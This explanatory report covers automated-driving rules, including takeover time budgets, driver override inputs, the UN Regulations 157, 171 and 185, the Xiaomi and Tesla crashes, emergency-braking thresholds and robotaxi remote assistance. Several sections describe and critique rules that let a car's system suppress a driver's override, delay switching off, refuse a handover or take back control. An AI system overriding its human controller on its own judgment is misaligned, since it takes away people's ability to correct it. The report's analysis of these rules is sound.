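Under paragraph 5.4.4.1.1, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. Severe vehicle failures include loss of electrical power, brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. For the automated system, the regulation gives the example of an essential component failing, such as an electronic control unit. One broken sensor doesn't count unless something else also makes the system unsafe. If only the sensor has failed, the car must request a takeover and still wait ten seconds.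 Manufacturers must declare which failures will make their cars skip the wait.

The driver can still take control after the manoeuvre begins, for example by taking hold of the wheel 12 seconds after the request while paying attention. By then the car has slowed from 130 to about 101 km/h, so a false takeover inconveniences the driver only slightly, although the traffic behind has had to brake. If the car reaches a standstill, the driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start.

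The wait is ten seconds at both 60 and 130 km/h, even though experiments suggest that the best time budget depends partly on speed. With the response times assumed in the earlier worked example, about 1% of healthy drivers would not have responded after ten seconds. The rule therefore prioritises avoiding false takeovers, which is reasonable as long as the car can drive safely in the meantime. It is less suitable in thick snow, when a request for the driver to take over may mean that the car will soon be unable to drive safely.

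### Which inputs count

Drivers don't have to wait for a request before they take control. The regulation treats each of their controls differently.

| Driver's input | Effect | Protection against accidents | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the wheel | Overrides the steering and switches the system off | The input must exceed a set force and duration | 6.2.5.1, 6.3.1 |
| Braking | Overrides the speed control if the driver brakes harder than the system | The system switches off only if the driver is also holding the wheel | 6.2.5.1, 6.3.2 |
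| Accelerating | May override the speed control | The system switches off only if the driver is also holding the wheel | 6.2.5.1, 6.3.3 |
| Using the indicator | Starts a takeover request | The input must exceed a threshold | 6.3.5 |
| Pressing the off switch | Switches the system off | The switch may need a long press, a double press or two inputs at once, and the driver must have control of the steering | 6.2.4 |
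| Taking hold of the wheel after a request | Switches the system off | The driver must be attentive | 6.2.5.2 |

These rules reduce the chance that an accidental movement leaves nobody driving. If a driver watching a film kicks the brake pedal, the car slows down, but the system continues to steer and issues a takeover request. The driver then has at least ten seconds to respond.

The regulation does not specify how much force a driver must apply to the steering wheel to override the system. The manufacturer has to choose a force and a duration, vary them according to whether the driver is attentive, and justify the choice to the organisation that tests the car. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or making head movements mainly directed towards driving. A manufacturer could therefore let someone who is watching the road override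 the steering with a light touch, and require more force from someone who is looking at a screen and may have knocked the wheel by accident. This would help a frail driver who has seen a hazard, but only if the camera recognises that the driver is attentive.

The regulation gives drivers more authority to override the system by braking than by accelerating. If a driver brakes harder than the system, the car must apply the extra braking. Pressing the accelerator only "may" take priority, and must not cause the system to break the regulation's other requirements. This difference is sensible because a driver who has collapsed may be leaning on the accelerator, and slowing down unnecessarily is usually less dangerous than speeding up unnecessarily.

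Drivers also need to know that they are driving once the system is off. Paragraph 6.2.6 therefore prohibits the car from switching automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. The car may give some steering help that fades as the driver adjusts, and safety systems such as emergency braking stay on.

### When the car may refuse

According to the introduction to the regulation, there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time". But under paragraph 6.3.6, the system may reduce or suppress the effect of a driver's input on any control if it detects that the input is creating an imminent collision risk. This paragraph takes precedence over the ordinary rules for steering, braking and accelerating where they conflict.

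If a driver takes the wheel and mistakenly swerves toward a car on the left, the system may suppress the steering input to prevent a crash. A suppressed input doesn't switch the system off, so it keeps driving.

But the driver may have swerved to avoid debris that the sensors had missed, judging that scraping the next car was better than hitting the debris at full speed. The system would then be blocking the override to prevent the only collision it had detected. Paragraph 6.3.6 permits this too, because it doesn't require the system to compare the collision it prevents with whatever the driver was trying to avoid.

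The car may suppress the driver's input only if that input causes an imminent collision risk, which the regulation defines as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. A merely clumsy or unwise input doesn't qualify. The regulation permits suppression but doesn't require it, so two approved cars may respond differently to the same swerve.

Drivers can't rely on the off switch to get round this. Paragraph 5.3.3 allows a driver to end an emergency manoeuvre by switching the system off, but paragraph 6.2.5.3 allows the car to delay switching off until the risk of an imminent collision has gone. Paragraph 6.3.7 also lets manufacturers use different override strategies after a severe failure, provided they declare them and have a testing organisation assess them.

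The driver can override the system except during a few seconds of extreme danger, when the manufacturer may have designed it to suppress the driver's input. Those may also be the seconds in which the driver most wants to intervene. The introduction could be reconciled with these paragraphs through the regulation's definition of an override as a driver input that has priority over the system. A suppressed input has no priority, so on this reading suppressing it does not deny the driver an override, but the introduction's promise becomes true only in an empty sense.

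Drivers may not find out that the car has suppressed their input. Paragraph 6.4.1 lists what the car must show the driver, which includes emergency manoeuvres but not suppressed inputs. The car must still record suppressed inputs under paragraph 8.2.1(d).

### The cars and their records

Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval under Regulation 157, for its Drive Pilot system, in Germany in December 2021. BMW later offered a Level 3 system in its 7 Series. An approved system may no longer be on sale, so these examples don't show which Level 3 cars buyers can order in late 2026.

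The cars record much of the data needed to judge the ten-second rule. Each one must log every takeover request and its cause, the start of every minimal risk manoeuvre, every time the system switches off and every collision it detects. If a driver steers out of a manoeuvre two seconds after it begins, the driver was probably slow but capable, and the automatic takeover seems to have been unnecessary. If the car comes to a stop with no input, the driver was more likely to have been asleep or ill.

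The minimum record can be too coarse to show whether somebody responded after nine seconds or eleven, because its timestamps are accurate only to within one second. The entry for a suppressed input doesn't have to identify the control or the strength of the suppression. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A note in the regulation mentions a proposed capacity of 2,500 entries, equivalent to about six months of use.

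The regulation leaves access to these data to national and regional law and doesn't provide for public totals. Unless manufacturers or authorities publish them, outsiders can't calculate how often drivers miss the ten-second limit, or how many of those drivers were fine.

### A safety case instead of fixed numbers

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes these rules, adopted two broader texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum voted on Regulation 185 at its session of 22–26 June. The regulation covers automated driving in general, in vehicles from small four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries.

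There are two texts because there are two treaties. Countries that apply a UN regulation under the 1958 treaty recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United States belongs to the 1998 treaty, which produces global technical regulations that don't bind anybody directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country is expected to begin incorporating a global regulation into its own rules, and must give written reasons if it decides that it cannot.

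Both texts depend less on fixed numbers than Regulation 157 does. In the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that they rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, supported by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

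Anyone can check a fixed ten-second wait with a stopwatch, and drivers who change cars can expect at least that long. But ten seconds may be too long in some emergencies and too short in others. A manufacturer could use a safety case to argue for a wait that adjusts to the traffic and the driver, as Liang and colleagues propose. The approval authority would then have to judge an argument about prediction errors, slow drivers and failed manoeuvres, which is harder than timing a car on a track.

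Some of that work is unfinished. A British paper of September 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that Regulation 185 contains some requirements with no specific provisions for assessing them, and some assessment provisions with no matching requirements. The UN is also drafting guidance on how manufacturers and authorities should interpret the new texts, and could adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). China has described a national regulation that is based on the global draft but more detailed, so countries may add back some of the precision that the international texts lack.

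The change is a matter of degree, because Regulation 157 already requires manufacturers to justify their steering thresholds and uses the "competent and careful human driver" as a benchmark where it has no specific rule. The draft guidance applies the same benchmark to the new regulation and says manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it.

The new texts also include a test of whether a person is "suitably engaged" in driving. The criteria include contact with the steering wheel and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a gaze directed at "the driving task relevant area". Regulation 157 similarly requires a driver responding to a request to hold the wheel and be attentive. Such a test can detect a driver who has grabbed the wheel while still looking at a phone, but it cannot establish whether a driver who is looking at the road has understood what is there.

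An amendment to the global regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, changed the wording for what happens if nobody takes over. In one table, it replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which describes the state the car tries to reach rather than what it does. "Mitigated" also means only that the risk is lower, so it suits a car stopped in a live lane better than "minimal" does. The same table still sets a numerical threshold for deceleration, at 4 metres per second squared.

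### When Regulation 185 takes effect

After the June vote, Regulation 185 can become law only once a six-month objection period has passed. The Secretary-General received the text on 28 July 2026, and the period runs from the United Nations notice of 30 July to the end of January 2027. Unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object, the regulation enters into force on the day it is adopted.

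Until then, it remains a draft under the treaty. Even after adoption, it will not take effect for countries that have objected, or for those that accept the text but give notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date. On this timetable, the regulation could enter into force about two months before the guidance on interpreting it is ready.

### The October 2026 proposals

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have already asked for changes in papers submitted to the UN working group on automated driving for its meeting in Sydney on 6–9 October 2026. Most of the papers concern the deactivation procedure, which passes control from the car to the person.

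**Ending a failed handover.** One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require the system to end the handover and fall back to a mitigated risk condition if the person is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out. If the person had asked to drive, the system could resume driving instead of stopping. In either case, it would have to explain promptly why the handover ended.

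The case for this rule is strong, because the alternative is a car that switches off with nobody in control. Regulation 157 already requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when a driver fails to respond, and the sponsors present several of their changes as clarifications, so the new text may already imply part of the rule. The main objection is to the engagement test, because if a camera loses sight of the driver's eyes, the car could stop on a motorway even though a capable person is holding the wheel. Stopping is also risky if the car has reached the limit of what it can do. But handing control to someone who isn't driving would seldom be safer, so these objections are better reasons to improve the test and ask the driver to take over earlier than to complete the handover.

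The same sponsors propose changing the test to let the driver's gaze move between several relevant areas, which would protect a driver who is checking a mirror before changing lanes. Regulation 157 already counts a look in the mirrors as attention. The sponsors would also replace the requirement to touch the steering wheel with one to be physically in a position to operate the controls, and require the driver to have responded appropriately to the handover. The last change would make it harder to pass by staring blankly ahead. But manufacturers and authorities could disagree about what counts as an appropriate response, whereas touching the wheel is easy to measure.

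**Reducing automatic control gradually.** Another proposal would have the system give up control gradually as the person takes over, and keep the vehicle safe until the handover is complete. A sudden release can make the car lurch if the driver is pushing against the automatic steering. Drivers who have just taken over under time pressure also tend to overreact, and some remaining support could soften their first movements. Regulation 157 similarly allows steering help after the system has switched off.

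While the system gradually withdraws its support, it and the driver both control the car, so turning the wheel by the same amount may have different results a second apart. If the driver has to swerve, even a short fade could weaken the correct response and end up blocking the override. The proposal partly addresses this by tying the reduction in support to the driver's inputs, so that a firm movement could end it quickly. If a crash happened partway through the fade, investigators would still find it harder to establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

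The most contentious proposal would let the system take back some or all control if the driver is not driving safely during a handover. Regulation 157 allows a car to suppress an input that creates an imminent collision risk. The proposed power would also cover a driver who takes the wheel and then drifts out of the lane, a failed takeover that a simple check for hands on the wheel cannot detect. A drowsy or startled driver is most likely to need such help in the first few seconds.

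It would also create new opportunities for false takeovers. If a driver swerves round debris that the system hasn't detected, the system may classify the swerve as unsafe. A driver who loses control to the car, regains it and loses it again may no longer know who should be steering. Whether the car should take over also depends on why it handed over control. If it was approaching its exit, it can probably still drive safely, but if snow has blocked its sensors, it has little basis for assessing the person's driving and may drive worse than they would.

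The proposed power would be easier to justify if it applied only while the system's sensors were still reliable and if it led promptly to a safe stop. The summaries describe it as part of the deactivation procedure, so a driver who has completed the handover would not remain subject to it indefinitely. It is therefore much narrower than a general right to correct bad driving.

Under a related proposal, when someone asks to drive a car that doesn't need a fallback user, the system would begin the handover only if it judged that person available. The sponsors worry that manufacturers could read the present text as requiring the car to begin a handover whenever a person asks. The change would stop a drunk or sleepy passenger from taking over a car that was driving well, provided the system recognised the problem. However, the system could also refuse a sober passenger because of a faulty camera.

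One of the remaining papers contains the proposal, mentioned earlier, for cases with too little time for a handover. The others deal with how the car prepares the person:

- If a driver isn't re-engaging as expected, warnings would have to become stronger or more frequent.
- An early notice that a handover is coming would not start the handover, so a manufacturer could give one without using up the driver's time.
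- Films and other activities that the car permits only during automated driving would stop when the handover begins. A film on the driver's own phone would be unaffected.

GlobalAutoRegs records no decision on any of these proposals. The Sydney agenda included a discussion of change requests, and the group planned a second phase of work, starting with a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026. The terms drafted for that phase require decisions by consensus, so the sponsors will have to persuade governments that prefer the existing text. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2028 "or sooner" for intermediate draft amendments and January 2029 as the deadline for final drafts. Regulation 185 could therefore be in force for a year or more before any of these changes is made.

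## Driver assistance, emergency braking and the driver's right to override

The ten-second wait protects people whom a Level 3 car has allowed to look away from the road. Level 2 drivers don't have that permission and must notice every hazard unprompted, so the rules don't guarantee them any minimum notice. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems. Under its definitions, only the driver is in charge and responsible, and the system must not limit the driver's ability to intervene at any time.

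If a Level 2 car resists its driver's steering, the driver is responsible for a manoeuvre they were trying to prevent. But if the driver's inputs always override the car's, the car will accelerate even when the driver has dozed off with a foot on the accelerator.

Drivers also pay less attention as the system improves. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) cites a study by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers accustomed to assistance were almost twice as likely to be distracted with it on as when driving manually. The driver, who remains fully responsible, may therefore be looking elsewhere on the rare occasion when the system fails.

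### What the driver can override

Under Regulation 171, a driver can override the system's speed control by braking or accelerating harder than the system does. Speed control resumes by itself after the driver accelerates, but after braking it must stay off until the driver takes a separate action. The driver can also override the steering assistance by steering, which must not take more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. Level 3 rules let the manufacturer set that force, so a frail driver is more assured of being able to override the steering at Level 2.

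The driver also has more authority through the accelerator than at Level 3, where pressing it only "may" take priority. This follows from leaving the driver in charge, but it means an accidental press has the same effect as a deliberate one.

Every car approved under Regulation 171 must also have automatic emergency braking. The assistance system may not switch off or suppress that braking while it is helping to drive.

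### From the first warning to an automatic stop

A Level 2 car checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. It can't rely on a missed takeover request to detect an inattentive driver, because it may never issue one. The table gives the latest times that the original version of Regulation 171 allows at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from when the driver lets go or looks away.

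| What the driver does | First warning | Stronger warning | Alert to take direct control | Automatic stop begins | Distance covered by then at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks away | 5 s | 8 s | 13 s | 18 s | 650 m |
| Lets go of the wheel | 5 s | 15 s | None specified | 25 s | 903 m |
| Lets go but watches the road | 10 s | 20 s | None specified | 30 s | 1,083 m |

The stronger warning must include a sound or something the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. A car that can change lanes at its own suggestion must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway, where that is possible and safe.

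Under the older rules in UN Regulation 79, as Mütze describes them, the car checked only for hands on the wheel. If it detected none, it gave its first warning after 15 seconds and switched the assistance off after a minute. At 120 km/h, the car had by then travelled 2 kilometres, and it stopped steering just when there was most reason to think that nobody was driving. Under Regulation 171, the car instead comes to a stop if the driver doesn't take over.

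Mütze, the automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), still considers five seconds too long for a driver to look away without a warning. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He also notes that a separate EU rule on distraction requires a warning after 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. A two-second limit would produce more needless warnings, but these do far less harm than needless stops, so the system can reasonably be much quicker to warn the driver than to stop the car.

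Another weakness of the timer is that a driver can count as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds. The manufacturer must have a strategy for drivers who keep looking away briefly, such as requiring a longer look at the road, but the regulation doesn't specify how strict that strategy has to be.

The car must lock the driver out of the system, but only after prolonged inattention has led to more than one automatic stop response since the car was started. The lockout lasts only until the next start, so a driver who has twice failed to respond could pull over, restart the car and use the system again. Manufacturers may set a stricter limit.

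GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists a first series of amendments to the regulation, since adopted, that lets some systems start manoeuvres by themselves and skip requests for the driver to hold the wheel. Governments adopted a second series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) describes the new text as letting a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel elsewhere.

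ETSC objects that a camera can confirm where a driver is looking but not what the driver is thinking about. The regulation's own introduction states that monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether the earlier versions had proved safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the answer was that each series adds uses and was not intended to correct safety deficiencies. That doesn't answer the question, because a driver whose hands are in their lap needs extra time to intervene even if the earlier versions worked well.

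### The Xiaomi crash in Tongling

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 carrying three students to an examination hit a concrete post on an expressway near Tongling, in eastern China. The car caught fire and all three died. *Xiaomi's Stock Slides After Chinese Tech Giant Shares Initial Details* (Xu, 2025) reports the manufacturer's account that roadworks had closed the car's route, that barriers diverted traffic into a lane on the opposite side, and that the company's Level 2 system, Navigate on Autopilot, was driving at 116 km/h.

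According to Fortune (2025), the system had been on for less than 20 minutes and had already warned the driver about taking her hands off the wheel. Carscoops gives the driver's inputs from Xiaomi's log, and 上观新闻's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), a Shanghai news report, gives the range of possible impact times.

| Clock time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and begins to slow down |
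| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver turns the wheel 1 degree right and presses the brake pedal 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the post at about 97 km/h |

The driver responded in less than two seconds, which is quicker than the average in takeover experiments. Her exact response time is unknown because the log rounds to whole seconds. But she braked gently and turned sharply. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts hard braking at about 60% of pedal travel and quotes an engineer who considered such a sharp turn at that speed extremely dangerous. Her response resembles the fast but poor takeovers that experimenters see when they give drivers very little time.

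Whether anyone could have stopped in time depends on how long after the warning the impact came. At an assumed full-braking deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 116 km/h needs about 65 metres to stop. If the impact came two seconds after the warning, the driver had about 30 metres left when she took over and would have hit the post at about 85 km/h even with full braking. If it came after four seconds, she had about 86 metres and could have stopped.

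A Chinese newspaper article, *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), puts the car 64 metres from the obstacle at the moment of the warning, which supports the shorter time. However, a car travelling at 116 km/h covers 64 metres in two seconds, so the newspaper may have calculated the distance from the time, in which case the figure isn't separate evidence.

TechNode (2025) contrasts these few seconds with Chinese guidelines from September 2024, which suggested at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver's return to control. In 南方都市报's *小米SU7事故后* (2025), a newspaper report on responsibility for the crash, Tsinghua University automotive researcher Zhang Kangkang said that two seconds may not have been enough. But he added that takeover time determines responsibility only at Level 3, so a late warning from a Level 2 car doesn't shift responsibility away from the driver.

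Zhang describes the levels correctly, but this doesn't establish that the driver could have prevented the crash. That depends on when an attentive person could first have recognised the diversion, which the times in Xiaomi's log don't show. The log also comes from the company whose product is in question. Xiaomi gave its data to the authorities two days after the crash and then published a statement that, according to electrive's *Xiaomi crash in China raises questions about autopilot* (2025), put some of the blame on the driver.

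Automatic emergency braking might have helped, but Xiaomi had not designed it for this kind of obstacle. TechNode reports that the system could brake for a stationary vehicle at night from speeds up to 120 km/h, but did not respond to cones, barriers or guardrails. The article links this limit to the risk of false braking. Barriers line most of a motorway, so a system that mistook even a few of them for obstacles in the lane would often brake unnecessarily. Xiaomi avoided this by excluding barriers altogether, but accepted that the system would not brake when one did block the lane.

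Road authorities responded first. Within days, motorway signs in Anhui, Jiangsu and Zhejiang were warning drivers about assistance systems, and Wenxuecity (2025) quotes one that told drivers to switch the systems off before roadworks. A sign one kilometre before the roadworks gives a driver at 116 km/h about 31 seconds' warning, far more than the Xiaomi's sensors gave. By May, Chinese authorities had tightened control of the promotion and deployment of driver assistance, according to Fortune (2025). OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), an entry in an incident database, reported in July that regulators were finalising stricter safety rules. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN meeting that the country was still developing a standard corresponding to Regulation 171.

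### The accelerator in Key Largo

Pressing the accelerator is sometimes the right way to override a car's braking. 上观新闻 describes a test driver, Kang Lin, who was driving at 90 km/h on an elevated road when his car approached a damaged "slow" sign with only its flashing red lights left. Kang expected the system to mistake the lights for a traffic light and already had his foot over the accelerator. When the car braked hard, he pressed the pedal and probably avoided being hit from behind.

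The same input had the opposite result in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, switched on when he dropped his phone and reached for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h, left the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

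Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla in a federal court in Miami. Tesla argued that McGee was solely at fault, because he was speeding, had taken his eyes off the road and had overridden the car's speed control with his foot. It said that "no car in 2019, and none today, would have prevented this crash". The plaintiffs accepted that McGee had been careless but argued that Tesla had made such carelessness likely. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, monitored their attention poorly and, according to the plaintiffs, exaggerated what the system could do. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

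On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. At the end of August, Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Tesla and the plaintiffs were largely addressing different questions. Tesla's argument was about the last few seconds, when the car responded to the driver pressing the accelerator, while the plaintiffs' was about the design that allowed an inattentive person to be in that position. Both can be right, and the divided verdict is consistent with that. But the verdict doesn't establish that the car should have ignored the accelerator. If cars always ignored it, Kang's would have kept braking in fast traffic.

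Kang and McGee differed in attention, since Kang was looking at the sign and McGee was looking for his phone. A car with a camera facing the driver could treat pressure on the accelerator as a deliberate override only if the driver is watching the road, and otherwise sound an alarm and keep braking. If the camera misread the driver's gaze, the car could block a correct override. Regulation 171 doesn't require this check, although it would require a warning once the driver had looked away for five seconds.

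### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

The US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 reported crashes. It set aside about half of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

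The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally overrode the automatic steering and switched it off. These 111 crashes show the danger of making steering assistance too easy to disengage.

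NHTSA found that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. That is a long time compared with the few seconds in Tongling. But under Regulation 171's limits, a driver who looked away just as a hazard appeared might not get a first warning for five seconds. In the 19 crashes with at least ten seconds, a car that met those limits would have given such a driver two warnings before impact.

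Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on driver attention. Cars with the update also crashed, so NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ24-009, when it closed the old one. It also noted that part of the remedy was optional for owners and easy for drivers to reverse. NHTSA's crash totals show that many drivers failed to intervene when they had time to. They can't show whether Autopilot was safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving, because NHTSA did not compare them with the distance the cars had driven.

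### Braking without asking

Automatic emergency braking follows the "report" rule from Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The car may sound a warning first, but it brakes without waiting for the driver to respond.

Most systems trigger braking based partly on the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind a stationary lorry, has a time to collision of two seconds. If the time to collision falls below a set threshold and the driver does nothing, the car brakes.

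A driver can often steer around an obstacle after it has become too late to stop. A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it must start braking when the time to collision is at least v/2a. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h. Moving 2 metres sideways takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, if the car can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared. Above roughly 50 km/h, a car that delays automatic braking until the driver can no longer swerve will therefore brake too late to stop before the obstacle.

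Drivers can usually cancel automatic emergency braking. UN Regulation 152, which covers these systems in cars, lets manufacturers treat any positive action that indicates the driver is aware of the emergency as an override, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. This helps prevent unwanted braking when a driver pulls out to overtake. But a driver who has slumped onto the accelerator or pressed the wrong pedal produces the same signal as one who floors it deliberately.

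The next table shows the effect of raising the threshold. The car again brakes at 8 metres per second squared, with no delay. The last column is based on 10,000 harmless approaches, in which the driver would have braked or steered in time. The lowest time to collision in these approaches is assumed to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds.

| Threshold | Highest speed from which the car stops in time | Result at 80 km/h | Needless brakings per 10,000 harmless approaches |
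|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 35 km/h | Hits the obstacle at 60 km/h | 13 |
| 1.0 s | 58 km/h | Hits the obstacle at 42 km/h | 62 |
| 1.4 s | 81 km/h | Stops just in time | 228 |
| 1.8 s | 104 km/h | Stops with 9 m to spare | 668 |

If one real emergency occurs for every 10,000 harmless approaches, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.4 seconds prevents one serious collision at 80 km/h but adds 166 needless brakings. This is worthwhile only if the average needless braking does less than 1/166 of the harm of that collision. Raising the threshold again to 1.8 seconds adds another 440 needless brakings and prevents nothing more at 80 km/h. Emergencies are probably much rarer than assumed here, which would make the ratio of needless brakings to prevented collisions even higher, as with the monitor for collapsed drivers.

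A threshold that rises with speed avoids some of this waste, because a slow car can wait longer before braking. The car can also wait if it detects the driver's foot already moving to the brake.

### Benefits and complaints

Automatic braking has large benefits on real roads. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crash rates. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often than similar cars without them, and their rate of such crashes with injuries was 56% lower. The same cars were hit from behind 20% more often. Needless braking may explain part of that increase, but so may necessary emergency stops that left the following driver too little room.

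Nobody has a comparable figure for how often these systems brake when there is no hazard, because most false takeovers never appear in crash records. Complaints are a poor measure of it. When NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in about 1.7 million Honda cars in February 2022, it had received 278 complaints, or one for every 6,100 cars. Many owners whose cars brake briefly for a shadow or a bridge will never report it, and some who do may have missed a hazard that the car detected correctly.

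### The US braking standard

In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which will require automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. A car will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 100 km/h. In the fastest tests with a stationary target, the driver also brakes, but not hard enough. The system must also brake when the car is about to hit a vehicle at up to 145 km/h or a pedestrian at up to 73 km/h. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

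Two tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in the road, which reflect radar strongly. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. In both tests, the system must not slow the car by more than 0.25 g, or about 2.5 metres per second squared, beyond the driver's own braking. These are sensible tests of familiar causes of false braking, but a car could pass both and still brake for a damaged sign like the one Kang encountered. They also don't measure how often a system brakes unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

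The standard also restricts switches that let the driver turn emergency braking off at driving speed, with an exception for police vehicles, whose drivers sometimes have to deliberately make contact with another car. A permanent off switch would let drivers turn off a badly tuned system, but some would leave it off and lose the protection. The restriction makes false activations more serious, because an owner whose car repeatedly brakes for no reason can't simply disable the system.

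The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, challenged the standard in court in January 2025. It argued that manufacturers could not practicably meet the no-contact requirement with available technology, and that trying would make cars brake when other drivers didn't expect it. The table supports part of this argument. Stopping from 80 km/h without help requires a threshold of about 1.4 seconds, which produces almost four times as many needless brakings as 1.0 second. But that ratio holds only if cars get no better at telling harmless approaches from dangerous ones, and the standard gave manufacturers five years to improve their sensors. The standard as issued applies to most new vehicles from September 2029, so no car on sale in October 2026 has to meet it.

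## Robotaxis and the people who advise them from a distance

A driver who disagrees with automatic braking can press the accelerator, but a robotaxi usually has nobody on board who is allowed to drive. When its automated system has low confidence in what to do, it sends a question to someone in an office, possibly on another continent.

US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how they use these remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only make suggestions. If nobody answers, the lorry should still be able to do something safe, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo's letter to the senator describes the procedure for its robotaxis in more detail:

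1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may slow down, stop or carry on in the meantime.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent with training in that type of question.
3. The agent answers the question or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

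Waymo's agents don't watch particular cars and wait for trouble. The company says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests for help themselves before anyone answers. It also describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross that path.

Some requests work like the approval rule from Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At May Mobility, another robotaxi company, the vehicle can propose a manoeuvre outside its normal driving behaviour, which remote staff may approve. If they don't answer, the vehicle doesn't carry it out.

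### What the companies disclose

The table draws on the companies' letters and on figures they later gave Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, who published them in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Latency here is the time a message takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the office.

| Company | Remote staff | One-way latency | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 on duty at any time, half of them in the United States and half in the Philippines | Median of 150 milliseconds from US offices and 250 from abroad | No, but a few can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 3 km/h |
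| Tesla | In Austin and Palo Alto; number not given | Not given | Yes, at up to 16 km/h, as a last resort |
| Zoox | In the United States; number not given | Up to 333 milliseconds | No |
| May Mobility | A "relatively small number" in Ann Arbor, Michigan | Usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, at worst 500 | No |
| Aurora | In Texas and Pennsylvania; number not given | Not given | No |

Waymo's creeping tool lets an agent prompt a car to move a short distance at fixed steering angles, to get it from a fast lane onto the hard shoulder. When Waymo wrote to the senator in February, it had never used the tool outside training.

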